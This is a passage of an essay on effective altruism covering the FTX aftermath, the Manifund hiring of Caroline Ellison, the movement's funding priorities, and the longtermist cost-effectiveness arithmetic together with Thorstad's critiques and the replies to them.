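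The word "produced" is therefore too strong. But "almost never" does little to stop a man who thinks he is the exception, and the movement kept celebrating Bankman-Fried, its most famous donor, after it had stopped recommending his path to most people. 80,000 Hours interviewed him on its podcast in the year FTX collapsed.

Bankman-Fried's case supports Mohler's argument less than one might expect, because Bankman-Fried broke the law and a defender of capitalism can condemn him as easily as a socialist can. He is more like Mohler's pirate than like the monster that bought all its land from willing sellers.

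### The quarrel over Caroline Ellison

Ellison pleaded guilty and went to prison. In September 2026 Manifund, a small platform that matches donors with projects, announced it had hired her. Chen and Carol (2026), in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund*, said she had already worked there for two months under the name "Carol". Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, wrote that he believed in redemption, felt a debt to the Future Fund and needed capable staff. Ellison had built a tool that caught several misrecorded transactions. She apologised again for what she did at FTX and said she understood why people might not want to work with her.

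Robinson objected publicly. He wrote that he believes in second chances but that trust has to be earned, and that Ellison had moved far too soon from prison for financial crimes to a job with influence over money and philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism would not hire anyone with a recent fraud conviction for a finance role, and it would stop giving Manifund a platform at its events. He said he was disappointed with the decision itself, not just its effect on the Centre's work.

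Chen, who posts on the movement's forum as Austin, called that response entirely reasonable and apologised for making the Centre's work harder. He also pointed out that Manifund moves about $10 million a year, a tiny part of the movement's giving. Manifund is still in litigation with the FTX estate over a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund, most of which it has passed on to charities and charitable projects.

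Robinson's argument is evidence against the criticism that effective altruists care only about results. He wrote about what people owe to those they have harmed, and the usefulness of an accounting tool did not change his mind. As he also said, nobody runs effective altruism, so he could shun Manifund but not overrule it.

### Where the money goes

In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis treats the hire as a symptom. He accepts that malaria nets are a good use of money but complains that the movement spends too little on them. By his count, Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, with nearly $490 million going to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis thinks much of the AI money pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that keep a privileged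 circle employed.

Davis's total is probably incomplete, since Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, put the year's giving at over $1 billion. More importantly, funding had changed by the time Davis published in November 2026. The $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 is more than six times what he counted for global health the year before. In July, Coefficient Giving called that increase a one-off surge, but its commitments now run through 2028. GiveWell expected its total grants in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion. Davis's figures fairly describe 2025, but they don't show that the movement has given up on the poor.

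Mohler's question about where fortunes come from also applies to the new money. The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, argues that such promises do not excuse reckless ways of getting rich. She cites Anthropic as an example because it warns investors that its technology could be catastrophic. The company's tie to effective altruism is disputed. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now denies any link.

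Scharpf, a development economist, does not object to measuring what charity achieves. Economists ran randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes years before effective altruism existed, and she wants the new billionaires to learn from that work. Mohler's complaint would still apply even if they did. An 80% pledge makes his joke about 12% look dated, but the donors still choose who gets help.

Their choices also depend on the stock market. Coefficient Giving warns that much of the future money it expects depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. A family that relies on donated nets has no say in any of this, just as it had no say when the American government cut foreign aid. Singer blames those cuts for far more deaths than any philanthropist's change of plan.

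## Future people and the charge of convenient conclusions

People not yet born have even less say over donors' money than the families who sleep under the nets. Longtermists think there could be so many future people that their interests should usually come first, and the best-known argument for this is mostly arithmetic. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares what $100 does for people alive now with what it might do for everyone who comes later. The paper became a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 Oxford collection co-edited by David Thorstad, who thinks such arithmetic is usually wrong.

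### What a hundred dollars buys

Greaves and MacAskill start with malaria nets, which save a life for every $4,000 spent, so $100 saves a fortieth of a life on average. They treat this as roughly the most good that money can reliably do within the next century. To show that reducing extinction risk does more good, they need to know how many people will live if humanity survives, how likely extinction is, and how much spending can reduce that risk.

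"The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives three estimates of the number of future lives. The most cautious is 10^14, or a hundred trillion, which assumes ten billion people a century for a million years, with nobody ever leaving Earth. The middle estimate is 10^18, which requires only a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system. Greaves and MacAskill believe any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because a galaxy full of people or conscious computers would have such a large population that even a slight chance of it makes up most of the average.

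Greaves and MacAskill admit that the effects of most attempts to help the distant future fade, but they treat extinction and a takeover by an artificial intelligence that nobody can remove as exceptions, because both would be permanent. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 by one in a trillion. With 10^14 lives at stake, $100 saves 100 lives on average.

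Their results for each $100, in lives saved on average, are:

| Use of the money | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, nets do much better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic work. Only AI safety spending still does better than nets, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on what such spending achieves. Their 0.1% is well below the 5% that AI researchers typically gave in a survey, but the claim that $1 billion would prevent one catastrophe in a hundred is their own estimate. That estimate would have to be 4,000 times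 too high for nets to do better.

This may well be less true now. They wrote when the only major foundation in the field spent under $30 million a year on AI, and they say the neglect of these risks is crucial to their argument. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since increased its spending many times over, and the next billion dollars will probably achieve less than the first billion did.

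The table also depends on the moral assumption that creating happy people is valuable. In MacAskill's example of the broken bottle, the child who gets hurt will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the missing trillions never exist, so they can't miss out. Some philosophers think we have strong reasons to improve people's lives but none to create extra happy ones. For them, extinction is terrible mainly for those it kills, and most of the numbers in the table no longer count. Greaves and MacAskill partly answer this with the example of a dictator who uses AI to rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. Those people would exist, so preventing their misery matters even to someone who sees no value in creating extra lives.

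### If the danger comes back every century

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that we should add up future lives, but disputes the calculations. His main point is that if humanity survives this century, it will still face new dangers in the next. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries. At ten billion people a century, that makes 40 billion future lives instead of a hundred trillion. If the risk is 1%, the total is about a trillion.

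This is awkward for longtermists, because many of them put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The higher they expect the risk to remain, the less value there is in preventing a single catastrophe. Bostrom had argued that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives, assuming humanity could last a billion years. But Thorstad points out that the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in every century for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long.

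He applies the same correction to a published estimate of spending on pandemics. Under one set of assumptions, the estimated cost of saving a year of life was $18 to $50. When he adds a 20% risk from all causes and counts only the danger removed this century, the cost rises to at least $35,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

With his 40 billion lives, the AI calculation is less decisive, since each $100 saves 0.04 lives, not much more than it would if spent on nets. However, anyone who puts the total risk at 20% probably attributes a good part of it to AI. If AI accounts for 10 percentage points instead of 0.1, the same spending prevents a hundred times as many catastrophes, and $100 saves four lives. The comparison again depends on what $1 billion can achieve, which nobody knows.

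The usual reply to Thorstad is that the danger may not recur every century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay from the effective altruists' forum, distinguishes risks like asteroids, which last as long as we are exposed to them, from risks like the arrival of superintelligent AI, which we may have to survive only once. The essay also shows how much depends on assuming a single fixed rate. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at least ten times lower. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should put humanity's chance of lasting that long at about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

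In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever make itself almost perfectly safe, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy it first. Those odds divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which hardly matters if that value was astronomical to begin with.

That is right about the first column of the table. Nets would save more lives per dollar than AI spending there only if the correction were a factor of about 40 trillion, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure of humanity's prospects. But the 10% figures are illustrations, and being unsure whether something is possible doesn't justify giving it a 10% chance. In the last column, after dividing by 100, AI spending still saves one life per $100, which is 40 times better than nets if the guess about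 the billion dollars is right.

So the overwhelming version of the argument depends on people acting on very small chances of enormous populations. Greaves and MacAskill concede that this assumption may be essential. Someone who won't let a one-in-a-billion possibility decide where the money goes can still care about existential risk, but has to compare it with malaria using evidence about what works.

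### Why the aliens stayed at home

Thorstad's other objection is about how many children people will choose to have. The Earth could support roughly ten billion people a century, but demographers expect the population to peak by about 2100 and then fall. The world's fertility rate has fallen from over 5 children per woman in 1965 to around 2.3 now. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

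Mohler had a similar thought about the whole universe in his Existential Comics note to "The Horny Universe Theory". The note discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we detect no radio signals from aliens if intelligent life should be common. One old answer was that civilisations invent the atomic bomb at about the same time as radio and destroy themselves. Mohler objects that survivors could rebuild, and that people came up with the theory because they were frightened of the Cold War. He proposes instead that comfortable aliens, like comfortable humans, find raising children "kind of a pain in the ass". He doesn't mention that people worry about falling birth rates now, as they worried about the bomb then.

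His idea affects the two larger columns of the table, which depend on people spreading through space or on computers that can think and feel. Thorstad shows how much such forecasts depend on their assumptions, even if people spread through space. In one model, where humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk beats global health spending as long as later risk stays below about 1.3% a century. If each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone moves on, the risk has to stay below about 0.15% a century.

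Mohler also gives the standard reply, as a joke. He imagines one species so obsessed with sex that its birth control fails, and it inherits the universe while the aliens who prefer poetry and video games die out. Some people similarly expect human groups that have many children to gradually outnumber everyone else. Thorstad answers that births are falling quickly even in those groups, and that their children often don't share their enthusiasm for large families. That is persuasive for the next few centuries, but over a million years it would take only one group that kept having many children to outnumber everyone else. The philosopher Richard Chappell adds that standard population models will no longer be a reliable guide once someone invents artificial wombs.

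Thorstad cites work by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that if the population does shrink, wars and famines, and not only extinction, could have a large effect on how many people ever live. A child saved from malaria may have descendants too, and Greaves and MacAskill leave them out of the comparison. They think it unlikely that bed nets are also the best thing for the far future, because that would be a "surprising and suspicious convergence". Their argument is similar to Mohler's about an "incredible coincidence".

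### What a coincidence can prove

If a landlord tells you that rent control makes housing more expensive, you learn almost nothing about whether it does, because he would probably say so either way. His interest in the matter doesn't show that he is wrong, either. The way to find out is to look at what happened to rents in cities that tried it.

Mohler's caption works the same way. If well-paid people would believe in giving away a tenth of their income whether or not they should, the number of clever people who believe in it isn't evidence for it. But the price of a mosquito net and the number of children who die without one don't depend on whether anyone finds them convenient.

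The belief is not obviously so convenient, either. It would suit a rich person better to believe they needn't give anything, and most people believe that without reading any philosophy. A well-paid socialist who thinks charity is no remedy can keep the whole paycheck with a clear conscience. That gives Mohler a reason to recheck his own view, but it doesn't refute that view, just as his caption doesn't refute theirs.

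The suspicion is stronger against particular longtermist conclusions. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society might do more for the far future by investing its money now and spending it later. A billionaire who applied that to his own fortune could feel generous while it grew. He also couldn't find out whether the money helped people in the far future, whereas a donor to a malaria charity can find out whether the nets arrived.

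Effective altruists have made this criticism of themselves. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argues that people reason towards conclusions they want, that this gets worse when only some people make the arguments, and that effective altruists are not exempt. For instance, researchers who decide that a cause is hopeless tend to leave it, so those who stay to estimate its value are mostly people who were already impressed. Zhang called the post half-baked and did not claim to have shown how common the problem is. A good test would be to check whether the mistakes in a representative sample of the movement's impact estimates mostly make projects look better than they are.

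### Rich white guys, counted

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had 2,166 valid responses, 76% from white people and 71% from men. If race and gender are independent among respondents, a little over half were white men. In the 2024 survey, 69% of respondents were men, 26% were women and 4% were non-binary. The survey relies on volunteers, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the movement to be mostly women.

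"Rich" is harder to check, because there is no comparable figure for income. Many respondents went to top universities, which usually leads to good pay. Respondents were also young (82% were 34 or under in 2020), and many worked for charities or governments. Singer wants his readers to make the comparison with northern Nigeria, and by that standard almost anyone with a graduate job in San Francisco or London is rich, as are most of Mohler's readers.

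### Abolition and "continue as is"

MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* to the abolition of slavery, which suggests he doesn't want things to continue as they are. He tells the story of Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who refused to use anything made by slaves and publicly shamed slave-owning Quakers until the Quakers expelled him. MacAskill thinks abolition was far from inevitable, and that without a few stubborn campaigners slavery might have lasted much longer, perhaps into the present.

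A Marxist has a reason to doubt that moral argument helped end British slavery. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once it no longer suited British capitalism. MacAskill sides with later historians who found that the slave trade was still profitable and that Britain paid heavily to end it. If they are right, moral argument can help destroy a profitable economic institution, which should encourage Mohler as much as MacAskill.

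In his 2025 essays, *Better Futures*, MacAskill shifts his focus further from whether humanity survives to how good its future would be. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of the good it could. Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future from 8% of the best possible to 10%. Making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%. This invented example shows why a longtermist might care more about what people value and who holds power than about extinction. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), he agreed that preventing extinction has more potential allies, while work on changing values is more neglected.

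Other longtermists have also written about institutions. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) includes better moral values and institutions among the ways to improve the far future. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) suggests that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals.

Mohler's phrase is closest to the truth about property. Abolition ended a form of ownership, and Parliament compensated the owners with about £20 million but paid the freed people nothing. Longtermists worry that a dictator with advanced AI could take control of everything and keep it forever. The monster in Mohler's note on Nozick ends up in much the same position by buying land, but longtermists have said far less about gaining control that way.
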